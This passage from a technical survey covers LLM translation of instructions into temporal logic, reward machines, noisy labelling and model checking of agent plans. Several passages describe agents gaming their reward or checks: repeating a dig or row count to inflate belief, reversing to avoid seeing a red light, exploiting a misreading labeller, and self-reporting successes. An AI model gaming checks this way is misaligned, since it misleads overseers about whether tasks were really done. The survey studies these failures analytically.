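Here *a* means that automatic mode is on, *e* and *h* are the two conditions, and *p* means that an override is permitted. The formula grants permission when neither condition holds. When either holds, it requires nothing, so permitting an override during EMCON satisfies it. To forbid that, *p* must be on the left of the arrow, as in G(p → (¬e ∧ ¬h)). Only 5 of the 30 attempts at this requirement were right, and four of the six models never got it right.

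**Invented events.** The wrong formula in the table requires the old copy only at the step where a check begins, so the agent could delete the original while the check is still running. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 75 incorrect translations of requirements into STL by GPT-5.4. In 30 of them, the model invented an event or other temporal operator; 26 had errors with numbers or units, and 26 had errors with signal names (some had more than one kind). One requirement begins "If the current surges past 75 amperes". The reference formula uses *current > 75*, but GPT-5.4 wrote *Rise(current > 75)*, which is true only at the moment the current crosses 75.

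This one is debatable because "surges past" describes a crossing in ordinary English, but the benchmark counts it as an event only if the requirement explicitly states the transition. Some of the 30 errors may therefore be disagreements about a convention. They would still matter to an administrator, because the two formulas permit different runs.

**"Each" and "all".** With the wrong formula in the table, the agent can delete the first original as soon as its own copy passes, while the second database is still waiting. If the two databases refer to each other, the administrator may have wanted to keep both until the end. The English often doesn't settle which reading is right. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, study this in a logic called ATL, where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means that the agents in A have a strategy to ensure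 what follows, whatever anyone else does. "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" has two translations:

- ⟨⟨R₁⟩⟩ G ¬h₁ ∧ ⟨⟨R₂⟩⟩ G ¬h₂ ∧ ⟨⟨R₃⟩⟩ G ¬h₃, where each rover can keep itself safe;
- ⟨⟨R₁, R₂, R₃⟩⟩ G ¬h, where the rovers can keep safe together, perhaps only with one another's help.

When a sentence has two readings, Aruta and colleagues accept an answer only if it contains both. GPT-5.4 with worked examples was right on 86% of all test sentences but on only 68% of the 31 such sentences. Models tended to merge the two readings or give just one.

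Translation systems misplace the scope of temporal operators in much the same way. Ye and colleagues' own system made this error with a rule for a 120-second antenna manoeuvre. The rule requires the pitch to stay under 1.2 degrees and, if it exceeds 0.8, to fall below 0.5 within 15 seconds. The system put the recovery requirement outside the "always", so it applied only at the first instant. In a sample of 100 errors that had passed NeuroNL2LTL's checks, Quansah and Bonnah attributed 41% to misplaced scope and 28% to confusion between operators such as until and weak until.

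The quantities in an instruction have to be converted to the units the environment uses. If those are seconds, metres and metres per second, "within half an hour" becomes 1800, "10,000 ft" becomes 3048 and "200 knots" becomes 102.89. Ye and colleagues give their model tools for these conversions, so it only has to decide what to convert. Templates written by people can also get conversions wrong. One reference formula in the benchmark was meant to keep a robot arm within 5 cm of a target, but it allowed only half a centimetre in each direction.

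**Invented propositions.** Nothing connects *r* to *o*. If a disk failure destroys the old copy, the agent has removed nothing, so *r* stays false and G(r → G n) doesn't restrict what happens to the new copy. Newcomb and Ochoa often saw models invent a second proposition for the opposite case when they could have negated one they already had. In Quansah and Bonnah's comparison, GPT-4o and other models of its generation used proposition names that weren't on the list they were given. A program that has the list can catch those names, but it can't catch a listed proposition used in the wrong place.

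### Why the scores range so widely

Published scores for translation run from under 30% to 100%.

| Study | Model | Material | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and colleagues | T5, fine-tuned | VLTL-Bench, placeholders supplied | 100% |
| English and colleagues | best combination of components | VLTL-Bench, from the raw sentence | 46–60% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o, plain prompt | 112 aerospace requirements | 43.8% |
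| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o, building a tree first | the same 112 | 88.4% |
| Quansah and Bonnah | GPT-4o, five examples | VERIFY, 13 technical domains | 14.7% |
| Quansah and Bonnah | NeuroNL2LTL | VERIFY | 27.8% |
| Ye and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | STL-Bench, English | 22% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | GPT 5.2, first attempt | 15 requirements from real documents | 83% |
| Aruta and colleagues | GPT-5.4 with examples | 218 sentences for ATL | 86% |

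Much of the spread comes from who supplies the propositions. VLTL-Bench, a benchmark by English and colleagues, has three sets of sentences, about a warehouse, a rescue mission and traffic lights. When placeholders replaced the propositions, as in "prop1 until prop2", a small fine-tuned model made no mistakes on any set. On the raw sentences, the best system scored between 46% and 60%. Even those scores look too high, because they almost exactly match the share of formulas that accept one supplied good trace and reject one supplied bad trace, and a wrong formula can pass that test. The best grounding method got every proposition right in only 13% of the warehouse sentences. Quansah and Bonnah found a similar dependence, as their system fell from 27.8% to 19.3% when they withheld the definitions of the propositions. Newcomb and Ochoa let the models make up their own propositions and judged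 the results by hand, so a formula didn't have to match a fixed vocabulary.

The kind of sentence being translated also matters. English and colleagues generated theirs from 43 patterns. The aerospace requirements average 43.7 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 15.3 in the academic benchmarks that Ma and colleagues also used. They also have more nested conditions, with 63% nesting them at least two deep, compared with 10% in the benchmarks. GPT-4o found 98.5% of the propositions in the aerospace requirements but got only 49 of 112 formulas right. Models did the reverse on VLTL-Bench, where they assembled formulas perfectly but failed at naming. These results are compatible because short sentences from templates leave little to assemble, while a fixed vocabulary makes naming hard. Real instructions to an agent would probably be hard in both ways, because people ramble and the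 agent's environment has its own names for things.

Scoring accounts for some of the rest. Ye and colleagues first compared each formula with the reference piece by piece, which counts *rotational_speed* as an error if the reference uses *rpm*. Claude Opus 4.7 got 26% of the English requirements right by that measure. When people checked a random 100 for meaning, they judged 53% correct. Aruta and colleagues saw a wider gap for GPT-5.4 when it was given no examples. Its formulas matched the reference exactly 21% of the time and had the right meaning 69% of the time.

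The age of the models also affects the scores. On the warehouse sentences with placeholders supplied, the same prompting method scored 50% with GPT-3.5-turbo and 88% with GPT-4.1-mini. Some of the lowest scores in the table come from 2024 models, and newer models would very likely beat every general-purpose model in it. But a better model can still choose the wrong reading of "every", because the ambiguity is in the sentence itself.

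GPT 5.2's 83% is probably the closest to the accuracy an administrator would have seen when that model was current, though 15 requirements is a small sample. A specification usually has several formulas. If errors were independent, five formulas, each with an 83% chance of being right, would all be right about 39% of the time.

### When the plan and the formula share a misreading

If the same model writes both the plan and the specification, their errors aren't independent. Suppose the model takes "until you check the new one" to mean that running a check is enough, whatever the result. It plans to copy the data, run the check and delete the original, even if the check reports a corrupt copy. When the administrator asks for a specification, the model writes *o* U *k*. The plan satisfies this formula, and the refinement test would pass too, but that would show only that the model had been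 consistent.

The best evidence on this comes from ordinary programs. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 903 faulty C programs that people had submitted to programming contests. They gave three models each program and its requirement, without saying that the program was faulty, and asked for a formal specification. These specifications are contracts that state what must be true before and after a function runs. A verifier, Frama-C, then tries to prove that the program meets them. Because every program was wrong, a faithful specification should have made the proof fail.

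Each of the three models produced a well-formed specification that was faithful to the requirement for only about a quarter of the programs. Most of the other specifications failed to parse, misstated the requirement or were too complicated to classify. False approvals, in which a specification let a faulty program through, were more dangerous but less common, at 185 of 2,709 specifications across the three models. In 74 of these cases the specification was too weak to expose the fault. In the other 111 it described the faulty code's behavior instead of the required behavior. This second kind accounted for 27 of the 33 false approvals from GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models. False approvals were most frequent on the simplest programs, those without branches or loops, where GPT-5.4 mini's specifications let through 29 of 72.

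Wang and colleagues tested contracts for C functions, not temporal logic, and they switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have hurt performance. They also sorted the specifications by running test cases, a method that agreed only moderately with human judgement. Still, a plan has the same role as the code in this experiment, because in both cases the model sees a detailed answer of unknown quality while it writes the standard for judging it.

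The study also found that specifications for 500 correct programs passed verification more often when the models saw only the code (22.7%) than when they also saw the requirement (18.5%), since a contract that mirrors the code is easier to prove. A developer who chose a specification writer by its pass rate would therefore tend to choose one that copies the code.

One remedy is to write the formula before any plan exists. Wang and colleagues tried something close to this. Their model first worked out what the requirement demanded without the code, then wrote the specification with the code in view. On the faulty programs, the number of faithful specifications rose only from 676 to 680. Rounds of revision with feedback from the verifier raised it to 799, but GPT-5.5 did best after one round and then got worse. Because the model saw the code before it finished, this doesn't cleanly test separation.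 An administrator could hide the plan entirely until the formula is written.

Using a different model for the formula should also help, but only to a limited extent, because different models can make the same mistake. Models from several companies got Newcomb and Ochoa's override requirement wrong, often by reversing the same arrow. Agreement among repeated runs of one model is also weak evidence that a formula is correct. In the same study, GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model but the least likely to produce the same formula again, partly because it wrote the same meaning in different ways.

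A second model could also act as a judge. Aruta and colleagues had six models compare translations with reference formulas, then checked their verdicts against those of human experts on 598 translations. The strongest translators were among the worst judges. GPT-5.4 agreed with the experts 57% of the time, while Llama-3.3-70B, an older model, agreed 82% of the time. GPT-5.4 mostly erred by being too strict, for example by rejecting a correct formula because the proposition was *patient_discharged* instead of *discharged*. Rejecting correct formulas wastes time, but it is safer than approving bad ones. However, these judges had a reference formula, which an administrator's judge would not have.

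### Whether people catch the errors

People who propose formal specifications for autonomous systems often say that a person, such as the administrator, can confirm one by reading it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *Surprisingly Tricky Logic*. Their 62 participants, some of whom already knew formal methods, judged whether sets of STL constraints would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a grid-based game of capture the flag.

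Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They leaned towards approval, so they did significantly better on valid specifications than on invalid ones. This is the wrong bias for a safeguard meant to catch invalid specifications. Participants also tended to be overconfident, especially those who knew formal methods, and were about as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones.

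*Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) followed this up by testing active learning, a teaching method in which people work with the material instead of only reading it. One group had no active learning, one had it, and one had it with feedback on their answers. Average accuracy was 65%, higher than in the earlier study, but the three groups did not differ significantly, so the increase can't be attributed to the teaching.

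People have trouble with even small LTL formulas, according to *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022). They might still do better with the database goal, a single line about two servers, than with the sets of constraints on an agent moving through space that both experiments used. The study used three written surveys and one round of think-aloud interviews with researchers and students. Participants translated between LTL and English in both directions and judged whether particular traces satisfied particular formulas. They made the most errors when translating from English to LTL.

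Several of the misconceptions they catalogue are easy to reproduce with the database:

- A missing "always". Someone writes ¬o → n and takes it to cover the whole run. Without the G it covers only the first step, when the old copy is still there, so it is trivially true.
- A weak "until". Someone reads *o* U *c* as true even if no check ever succeeds, as long as the old copy stays.
- An exclusive "until". Someone assumes that *o* must become false once *c* is true. In fact *o* U *c* leaves the agent free to keep the old copy forever after.

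The error in the antenna formula was also a missing "always", and confusion between *until* and *weak until* caused a good part of NeuroNL2LTL's errors. People and models seem to make some of the same mistakes. A reviewer who reads *until* loosely will approve a formula from a model that wrote it loosely, so human review gives less protection than it would if the two made unrelated mistakes.

### Aids for the person who has to approve

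With most of the available aids, the person doesn't have to rely on the formula alone. The simplest aid is an explanation in English. Newcomb and Ochoa had each model add a paragraph or two on how its formula matched the requirement. They found these explanations helpful when grading difficult translations, but didn't test them on people without training in logic. A model that wrote the arrow backwards may also describe the formula as if the arrow were right, and the explanation will then look fine. NeuroNL2LTL avoids this by generating its explanation from the formula and the definitions of the propositions, without the original instruction. The administrator can then compare the explanation with the instruction.

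Newcomb and Ochoa describe another system, nl2spec, in which the model explains its formula by listing which fragment of the sentence became which part. The user can then correct the translation of one fragment without rewriting the rest. This should work well for a misread word like "unless". It would help less with an error of scope, where every fragment is translated correctly but the brackets are in the wrong place.

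Pictures might help with scope. The tool ltl2timeline, which Newcomb and Ochoa recommend, draws a formula as a set of timelines. Ma and colleagues' system can display its tree as a diagram, in which an engineer could see that a condition is attached to the wrong branch. Their 88.4% came from the fully automatic version, so it doesn't show how many more errors an engineer would find. Participants in *Surprisingly Tricky Logic* did poorly with specifications presented in several forms, so a diagram may not be enough.

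Restricted templates address the problem earlier. In a structured language such as FRETish, used by the requirements tool FRET, an engineer writes requirements in a fixed form that a program can translate unambiguously. The drawback, as Newcomb and Ochoa point out, is that the engineer has to learn the form and know where it fails. A template also can't express a requirement that nobody foresaw. For a common operation like moving a database, somebody who knows the logic could write the template once, and administrators would only have to fill in the server names.

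A system can also ask a person for help. Ye and colleagues mention an earlier translator for robot commands that asks the user clarifying questions, and English and colleagues describe one, ConformalNL2LTL, that passes a piece of the formula to a person when its statistical confidence is too low. Questions can resolve a sentence with two readings, provided the model finds both. In Aruta and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 produced both readings for about two thirds of such sentences, so a system built on it would have missed the chance to ask about the rest.

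The most promising questions may be about runs instead of formulas. If a model produces both *o* U *c* and *o* U *k*, the equivalence test already yields a trace that satisfies one but not the other. A program could then ask the administrator, who needs no logic to answer, "The agent deletes the original when it starts the check. Is that all right?" English and colleagues include a good and a bad trace with every sentence in VLTL-Bench, and they suggest that translators could use such examples as feedback.

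This fails if all the candidate formulas share an error, as they might have with the override requirement. A program can then list runs that a single formula accepts, starting with the shortest. For G(n → ¬o), one of the first would be {o}, {}, which means "the agent deletes the only copy and stops". An administrator who sees that will know something is wrong. Subtler errors appear only in longer runs, and the administrator may have to read thousands of harmless runs first.

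## Deciding when a subgoal counts as done

Even if the administrator ends up with exactly the right formula, a program applies it to labels, and the labels can be wrong.

Suppose the labelling function sets *n* to true when the new database has as many rows as the original. The agent copies the data with a tool that replaces every accented letter with a question mark, which damages thousands of names but leaves the row count unchanged. The agent then counts the rows and deletes the original.

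| Step | What happens | Labels | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the data is on the old server | {o} | {o} |
| 2 | the agent makes a damaged copy | {o, n} | {o} |
| 3 | the agent counts the rows | {o, n, k} | {o, k} |
| 4 | the agent deletes the original | {n} | {} |

The automaton reads the labels, ends in *moved* and accepts the run. On the true trace it would have ended in *lost*. (This isn't a staged loophole, because the subgoal F n was never met.)

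Errors in the other direction also do harm. If a network timeout makes the labelling function mark *o* as false before any copy exists, the automaton enters *lost* even though the data is safe, and that one wrong label determines the verdict on the whole run.

### Where labels come from

| Source | How it might decide *n* | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written code | compare the two databases | the programmer didn't foresee this kind of damage |
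| Code written by a model | the same, from a description of the task | the model misread "intact", perhaps as it did in the plan |
| Vision-language model | look at a screenshot of the server's console | a finished progress bar looks the same for a good copy and a bad one |
| Records of tool calls | the copy command returned no error | the command ran correctly on the wrong data |

Outside a simulator, a programmer writing the labelling code by hand has to choose a test. Comparing every record would have caught the question marks, but this is slow on a large database, and the original may change while the comparison runs.

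A model can also write the labelling code. In *ARM-FM*, by Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), some models were better at writing the reward machine than the labelling code. Another option is to train a classifier on examples that people have labelled. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) train one on recorded runs in which every proposition is labelled at every step. Their classifier can then supply labels for any reward machine that uses the same propositions.

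Records of tool calls are good evidence of what the agent did, so they suit *k* (a check is under way) better than *n*, which is about the result. They miss anything another program does, such as the cleanup job that emptied the temporary folder. The software that runs the tools should write the records, because an agent that reports its own successes is supplying its own labels.

### RM-VLM

RM-VLM gets its labels from a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Parac, Ardon and colleagues tested it on twelve tasks in three simulated settings: a grid of coloured shapes, a robot arm with a drawer, a window, two lock buttons and a cube, and a room seen through the agent's own camera. One model, Gemma-4-31B, did both the language and the vision work. The system has five steps:

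1. The language model reads all the task descriptions for a setting and writes one list of propositions, such as "the drawer is open".
2. For each task, it writes a small reward machine for every part that the agent can do independently, and a program combines these into one machine.
3. The vision-language model goes through recorded episodes and marks the steps at which each proposition holds.
4. A small neural network learns to reproduce these labels, because querying the large model at every step of a live run would cost too much.
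5. An agent trains on the reward that the machine and the labels produce.

The second step is a decomposition, and the model did it well. Given propositions written by an expert, it produced a machine equivalent to the expert's in all 120 runs. With its own propositions it succeeded in 114 of 120, and the other six machines were malformed, for instance because they allowed two different moves on the same labels. (Two machines counted as equivalent if they accepted the same minimal sequences of labels, up to length 15.)

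Writing the parts separately made a large difference. When asked for one machine for the whole task, the model failed every time on three robot-arm tasks that can be done in more than one order. All twelve descriptions are short and clear, such as "Open both the drawer and the window", which is probably partly why these scores are much higher than those for translating engineering requirements.

The labels were less reliable than the machines. In the robot-arm setting, the vision-language model was right about "the cube is in the drawer" in 99.3% of frames and about "the drawer is unlocked" in 98.3%. The second judgement is mostly about colour, because a locked drawer has a red handle. Accuracy fell to 74.6% for "the drawer is open" and to 59.0% for "the window is fully open". The window was fully open in only 36.1% of frames, so always answering "no" would have been more accurate, at 63.9%.

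### A belief over machine states

The simplest way to use such labels is naive tracking, which treats each label as true and moves the machine accordingly. RM-VLM instead keeps a belief, a probability for each state the machine might be in. It starts with probability 1 on the start state and updates after every set of labels:

new(u′) ∝ Σᵤ old(u) · Σ_L P(L | u) · P(L̃ | L)

Here L̃ is the set of propositions that the labeller marked as true, and the inner sum runs over every set L that would move the machine from u to u′ if L were the true set. For each such L, the program multiplies three numbers: the old belief in state u, the prior probability of L in that state, and the chance that the labeller would output L̃ if L were the true set. It adds up the products that lead to each new state, then scales the totals so that they sum to 1.

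Parac, Ardon and colleagues give an example in which the task is to reach a red object on the grid. Six of the 64 cells contain an object. There are two objects of each colour, and each object is a circle or a triangle. The labeller reports a true proposition 90% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. At the first step it reports only "red".

| What is really there | Prior | Chance of the report "red" alone | Product | Machine |
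|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 58/64 | 0.0407 | 0.0369 | stays at the start |
| a green or blue object | 4/64 | 0.0005 | 0.00003 | stays at the start |
| a red object | 2/64 | 0.0772 | 0.0024 | accepts |

After scaling, the probability of the start state is 0.94, while naive tracking would already have marked the task as done. If the labeller reports "red" and "circle" together, the probability of the accepting state rises to 0.84. The shape report matters because the prior rules out a colour without a shape, and two false reports at once are unlikely.

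The prior can also include physical constraints. The robot has to unlock a drawer before opening it, so a mistaken "open" on a locked drawer needn't advance the machine. Similarly, an administrator could rule out an intact copy on a disk smaller than the database.

### What wrong labels cost

Parac, Ardon and colleagues measured the effect of labelling errors by comparing agents trained with the vision-language model's labels to agents trained with true labels. Experts supplied the propositions, machines and priors, so the experiments tested the labels and the belief, not the complete system. The table gives success rates for three robot-arm tasks.

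| Task | Naive tracking | Belief | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and the window | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Close the drawer and the window, then lock both | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The belief made up for the bad labels on the first two tasks but not on the third, Close+Lock. The researchers point out that only this task requires the labeller to recognise a closed drawer and a closed window, which it does least reliably.

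The agents with naive tracking used machines without the extra states for things like "unlocked", so some of the belief's advantage may come from those states. A different learning algorithm also reached 0.92 on Close+Lock with reward from the same vision-language model, so the drop to 0.53 isn't due to the labels alone.

A second experiment isolates the effect of label noise. The grid's labels are almost perfect, so the researchers flipped each one at random with a fixed probability. In the Logic task, the agent must visit all six objects in a set order of colours. In the Safety task, it must visit a red, a blue and a green object while avoiding triangles.

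| Labels flipped | Logic, naive | Logic, belief | Safety, naive | Safety, belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.79 |

With an error rate of 2%, naive tracking put the machine in a wrong state in 46% of Logic episodes and 37% of Safety episodes. Every step has five labels and an episode has many steps, so even a low error rate leaves many chances for a mistake.

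The belief update requires an estimate of the labeller's error rate on each proposition. Parac, Ardon and colleagues estimate these rates from recorded runs with known true labels, which someone still has to provide. A rough estimate can be enough when errors are rare. At a 2% flip rate on Logic, assuming twice the true rate lowered success only from 0.79 to 0.77. At 5%, the same mistake lowered it from 0.52 to zero, because the belief became too spread out for the agent to learn from.

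### Learning the machine from noisy labels

RM-VLM starts from a description of the task. Prob-IRM, the system in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026), has no such description, so it must learn the reward machine from noisy runs while the agent trains.

It first turns each sensor reading into a probability. Suppose a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not coffee is present, and 2 of the 108 cells in an office have coffee. In one visit to every cell, the sensor would give an average of 1.98 correct alarms and 1.06 false ones. So the probability that an alarm is correct is only 0.65.

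From each noisy run, Prob-IRM samples ten definite traces that could have produced it. A logic-based learner then looks for a simple machine that classifies most of these traces correctly. It can ignore a trace for a penalty, which is larger for traces that appear often in the samples. The method assumes that the end of a run and its success or failure are known for certain, perhaps because a person is supervising. When the system's belief differs too much from these known outcomes, it learns a new machine.

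Parac, Nodari and colleagues tested this on six tasks, mostly with noise in the sensor for the first event the task requires. Even when a detection was only 80% likely to be right, Prob-IRM performed nearly as well as agents given a correct hand-written reward machine on nearly every task. A learner that treated every label as correct did well on most tasks without noise but much worse with it. At the same 80%, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but they began to struggle with four and mostly failed with five, because the chance of a run without label errors falls exponentially as the sequence grows.

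In one test, with noise in every sensor, the learned machine did better than the correct one. At each step, false "coffee" and "office" readings had a small chance of moving the correct machine straight to success. These chances added up over an episode, so the system sometimes marked the task as finished too early. The learned machine's belief in success grew more slowly.

A specification learned from successful runs can also omit a subgoal. If the agent can reach the office only after visiting the coffee machine, the simplest state machine that fits the runs requires only reaching the office. Similarly, a system that learned from careful migrations, where a good copy was always made before the original was deleted, could conclude that the task is to delete the original.

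### Errors that repeat

All these updates treat the errors at different steps as independent. Parac, Nodari and colleagues show that when they aren't, an agent can become more confident without learning anything new. If it stays in one cell while the coffee sensor keeps firing, its belief that it has found coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96. They add that this had little practical effect in their experiments.

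It had a large effect in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024). In one task, an agent must dig up gold and deliver it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from pyrite. If it gives a cell a 30% chance of containing gold, digging there twice raises its belief that it has dug up gold to 51%, and k digs raise it to 1 − 0.7^k. The true chance stays at 30%, because digging again doesn't change what the cell contains. Trained agents dug at the same cell repeatedly. In another task, an agent had to clean a kitchen but often stayed in the foyer, where its belief that the chores were already done rose with every step.

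Under naive tracking, an agent with a forward-facing camera learned to reverse through an intersection, which kept it from seeing whether the light was red.

These agents received the true reward during training, and the labels affected only their beliefs about what they had already done. In RM-VLM the labels also determine the reward, which rises with the belief in success. An agent could therefore be rewarded for finding a view that the labeller misreads and staying in front of it. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* reports a similar kind of exploitation in one of the methods it compares, which trains a network to predict the reward for a whole task directly. On robot tasks, agents trained against this network scored highly by its predictions but almost zero by the true labels. Agents trained with a reward machine and a learned labelling function did much better on the same tasks, so labelling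 each proposition separately may make the reward harder to exploit.

Li and colleagues correct for repeated errors by training a network to estimate the machine's state from the whole history, so it can learn that a second dig in the same cell adds no new evidence. Their agents did about as well as agents given the true labels. But they have to train a new network for each new task, and the training requires the true machine states.

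For the database, suppose an intact copy always passes the row count and a damaged one passes 30% of the time. If half of all copies are damaged, one pass raises the probability that a copy is intact to 77%. Repeating the count on the same copy gives the same result, so after five passes the probability is still 77%. Treating the passes as independent would wrongly raise it to 99.8%, and an agent rewarded for raising this estimate would learn to repeat the row count instead of comparing records.

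The 30% pass rate for damaged copies could also change. An administrator would measure it on copies damaged by ordinary faults, but an agent trained on the row count might learn a fast way of copying that preserves the count and little else. Almost every damaged copy would then pass, while the belief would still be based on the old rate.

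## Checking a plan before it is carried out

A checker has nothing to observe before a run begins, so it has to predict the labels from a model of what each action does. If one of the predicted runs violates the goal, the agent can still change the plan, because it hasn't touched the original database yet.

### A plan with one branch

Suppose the agent proposes this plan:

1. Copy the data to the new server.
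2. Check the copy.
3. If the check fails, copy the data again.
4. Delete the original.

Model checking starts by turning the plan into a transition model, a finite set of states with arrows from each state to the ones that can follow it. If copying produces either an intact copy or a damaged one, the check is always accurate, and deletion always works, then the plan has nine states.

| State | What has just happened | True | Next |
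|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing yet | {o} | B or C |
| B | the copy came out intact | {o, n} | D |
| C | the copy came out damaged | {o} | E |
| D | the check reports success | {o, n, k} | H |
| E | the check reports failure | {o, k} | F or G |
| F | the second copy came out intact | {o, n} | H |
| G | the second copy came out damaged | {o} | I |
| H | the agent deleted the original, and a good copy remains | {n} | end |
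| I | the agent deleted the original, and no good copy remains | {} | end |

A model checker looks for violations, so it next builds an automaton for the negation of the goal, ¬Φ. On finite traces, it only has to swap the accepting and non-accepting states of the automaton for Φ. The automaton for Φ accepts in *moved*, so the one for ¬Φ accepts in *working* and *lost*.

The checker then combines the plan and the automaton into one system whose states are pairs, such as (A, *working*). Each time the plan enters a state, the automaton reads the propositions that are true there. It stays in *working* from A to G, since *o* is true in all those states, and then goes to *moved* in H or to *lost* in I.

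Finally, the checker searches for a reachable pair in which the plan has ended and the automaton for ¬Φ accepts. The pair (H, *moved*) doesn't qualify, but (I, *lost*) does. The run A, C, E, G, I leads to it, with the trace {o}, {o}, {o, k}, {o}, {}. In this run, both copies are damaged, and the agent deletes the original without having checked the second copy. The checker returns the run to the language model as a counterexample, which the model can use to repair the plan. If the search had covered every pair and found nothing, the plan would satisfy Φ on every run of the transition model.

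The natural fix is to check the second copy too, delete the original only after a successful check, and otherwise stop. The checker also rejects this plan, because if both copies are damaged, the plan stops with the data safe but the database not moved. The trace in that case is {o}, {o}, {o, k}, {o}, {o, k}, which ends with the automaton in *working*.

### Goals that no plan can guarantee

Allowing more than two attempts wouldn't help. As long as every attempt to copy the data can fail, any plan has a run that either loses the data or leaves it on the old server. Φ requires success on every run, so no plan can satisfy it.

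The administrator would probably settle for a plan that never loses the data and has a chance of completing the move. LTL can't express the second part, because a plan satisfies an LTL formula only if all its runs do. Computation tree logic (CTL) can. It is a branching-time logic, which means that it describes the tree of possible futures, and it puts a quantifier in front of each temporal operator: A for "on every path" and E for "on some path". The weaker goal is

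AG(o ∨ n) ∧ EF(end ∧ n ∧ ¬o)

The repaired plan satisfies this. EF requires only that success be possible, so a plan that gives up after one failed copy also satisfies it, as does one that decides at random whether to start.

Other goals are infeasible because of physical limits, and a language model may not detect this. *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that tests for such limits before any plan exists. A language model translates the operator's instruction into signal temporal logic, and the filter splits the formula into parts joined by "and". For each part, it computes the set of starting positions from which the vehicle could satisfy that part despite disturbances. If the vehicle's actual starting position is outside one of these sets, the filter rejects the mission and identifies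 the part responsible, which the language model then explains to the operator.

In one test, a driverless school bus had to reach three pick-up points within half an hour, starting at 8:30. The only way to the third led through a school zone that was closed from 8 to 9. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 all wrote the closed zone into their formulas correctly enough for the filter to reject the mission. But when the researchers asked them whether the mission was feasible, GPT-4o answered that it was, and the other two answered that it might be. The test shows that a model can state a constraint and still fail to work out its consequences, but it covers a single mission and the models are now old. A current model might well detect the problem.

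The filter tests each part separately, so it can approve parts that are impossible together, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. It can also replace φ U ψ with the stricter pair G φ and F ψ to speed up planning. On one drone mission, this cut the planning time from 286 seconds to 41. In the database example, however, the instruction (o U c) ∧ F ¬o, "keep the old copy until a check succeeds, and remove it at some point", would become G o, F c and F ¬o. The filter would approve all three because each is feasible alone, but G o contradicts F ¬o, so a planner using the simplified formula would find no plan for an ordinary task.

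### When a language model writes the transition model

The nine-state model above depended on a person knowing that copying can fail. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) relied on a language model instead. They used a simplified version of PlanBench, a benchmark of planning problems described in English, where the only task was to decide whether a given plan is valid. The language model wrote a transition model and an LTL formula for each plan, and the model checker NuSMV used them to determine whether the plan was valid. The transition model had a true-or-false variable for each fact, a rule for each action with its preconditions and effects, and a counter that kept the actions in order. The formula was typically F(goal).

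Ramani and colleagues also had the language models judge the plans directly, without NuSMV. The F1 score in the table combines precision (the share of approved plans that were valid) and recall (the share of valid plans that were approved).

| Model | Method | No verdict | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | writes the model and formula | 34.6% | 52.1% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5 | writes the model and formula | 6.9% | 95.9% | 96.3% |
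| GPT-4o | judges the plan directly | 0% | 80.4% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5 | judges the plan directly | 0% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

GPT-5's 96.3% leaves out the 6.9% of plans for which its output couldn't be parsed. Counting those as errors would lower its accuracy from 95.9% to about 89%. GPT-5 was more accurate and about three times as fast without the model checker.

On this benchmark, the formal check made the verdicts slightly worse, although 99.4% of the plans it approved were valid. A formal model also gives a person something to inspect, but nobody verified that the transition models described the plans correctly. Ramani and colleagues report that some of GPT-5's models passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do.

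Suppose, for example, that the language model leaves out the possibility of copying failing in the database plan. State A then leads only to B, so the plan's only run is A, B, D, H. NuSMV would correctly report that this run satisfies Φ. The mistake removes the run that would have exposed the fault, and it produces no error message.

Older results on planning languages suggest such mistakes were once very common. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o described planning problems in PDDL, a standard planning language. Of its descriptions, 96.1% were well-formed but only 24.8% were correct, and the best fine-tuned model got 34.2% correct. GPT-5's scores on PlanBench suggest models have improved a lot since then, though PlanBench measured verdicts and not the descriptions behind them.

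Some systems use temporal logic in plan verification without testing the plan against a formula. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) translates a household task into LTL but uses the Spot library only to check the formula's syntax. A language model then goes through the plan one action at a time, using the neighbouring actions and the formula's propositions to decide whether to keep, move or remove the action, or add a missing step. The paper's formula for making tea is F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve), which a robot could satisfy by serving first and heating the water last.

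In the same paper, Grigorev and colleagues tested how much the LTL translation and the language model's review each contributed. They compared the corrected plans with reference plans and counted the actions that were out of place. With both components and Claude as the reviewer, plans averaged 9.47 such errors. The average was 9.80 without the LTL translation and 16.48 without the language model's review. Almost all of the improvement came from the model's informal judgement, so these results provide little evidence about formal checking.

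### Requirements taken from the user's request

An agent can obey every safety rule and still not do what the user wanted. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by deriving some of the requirements from the user's request.

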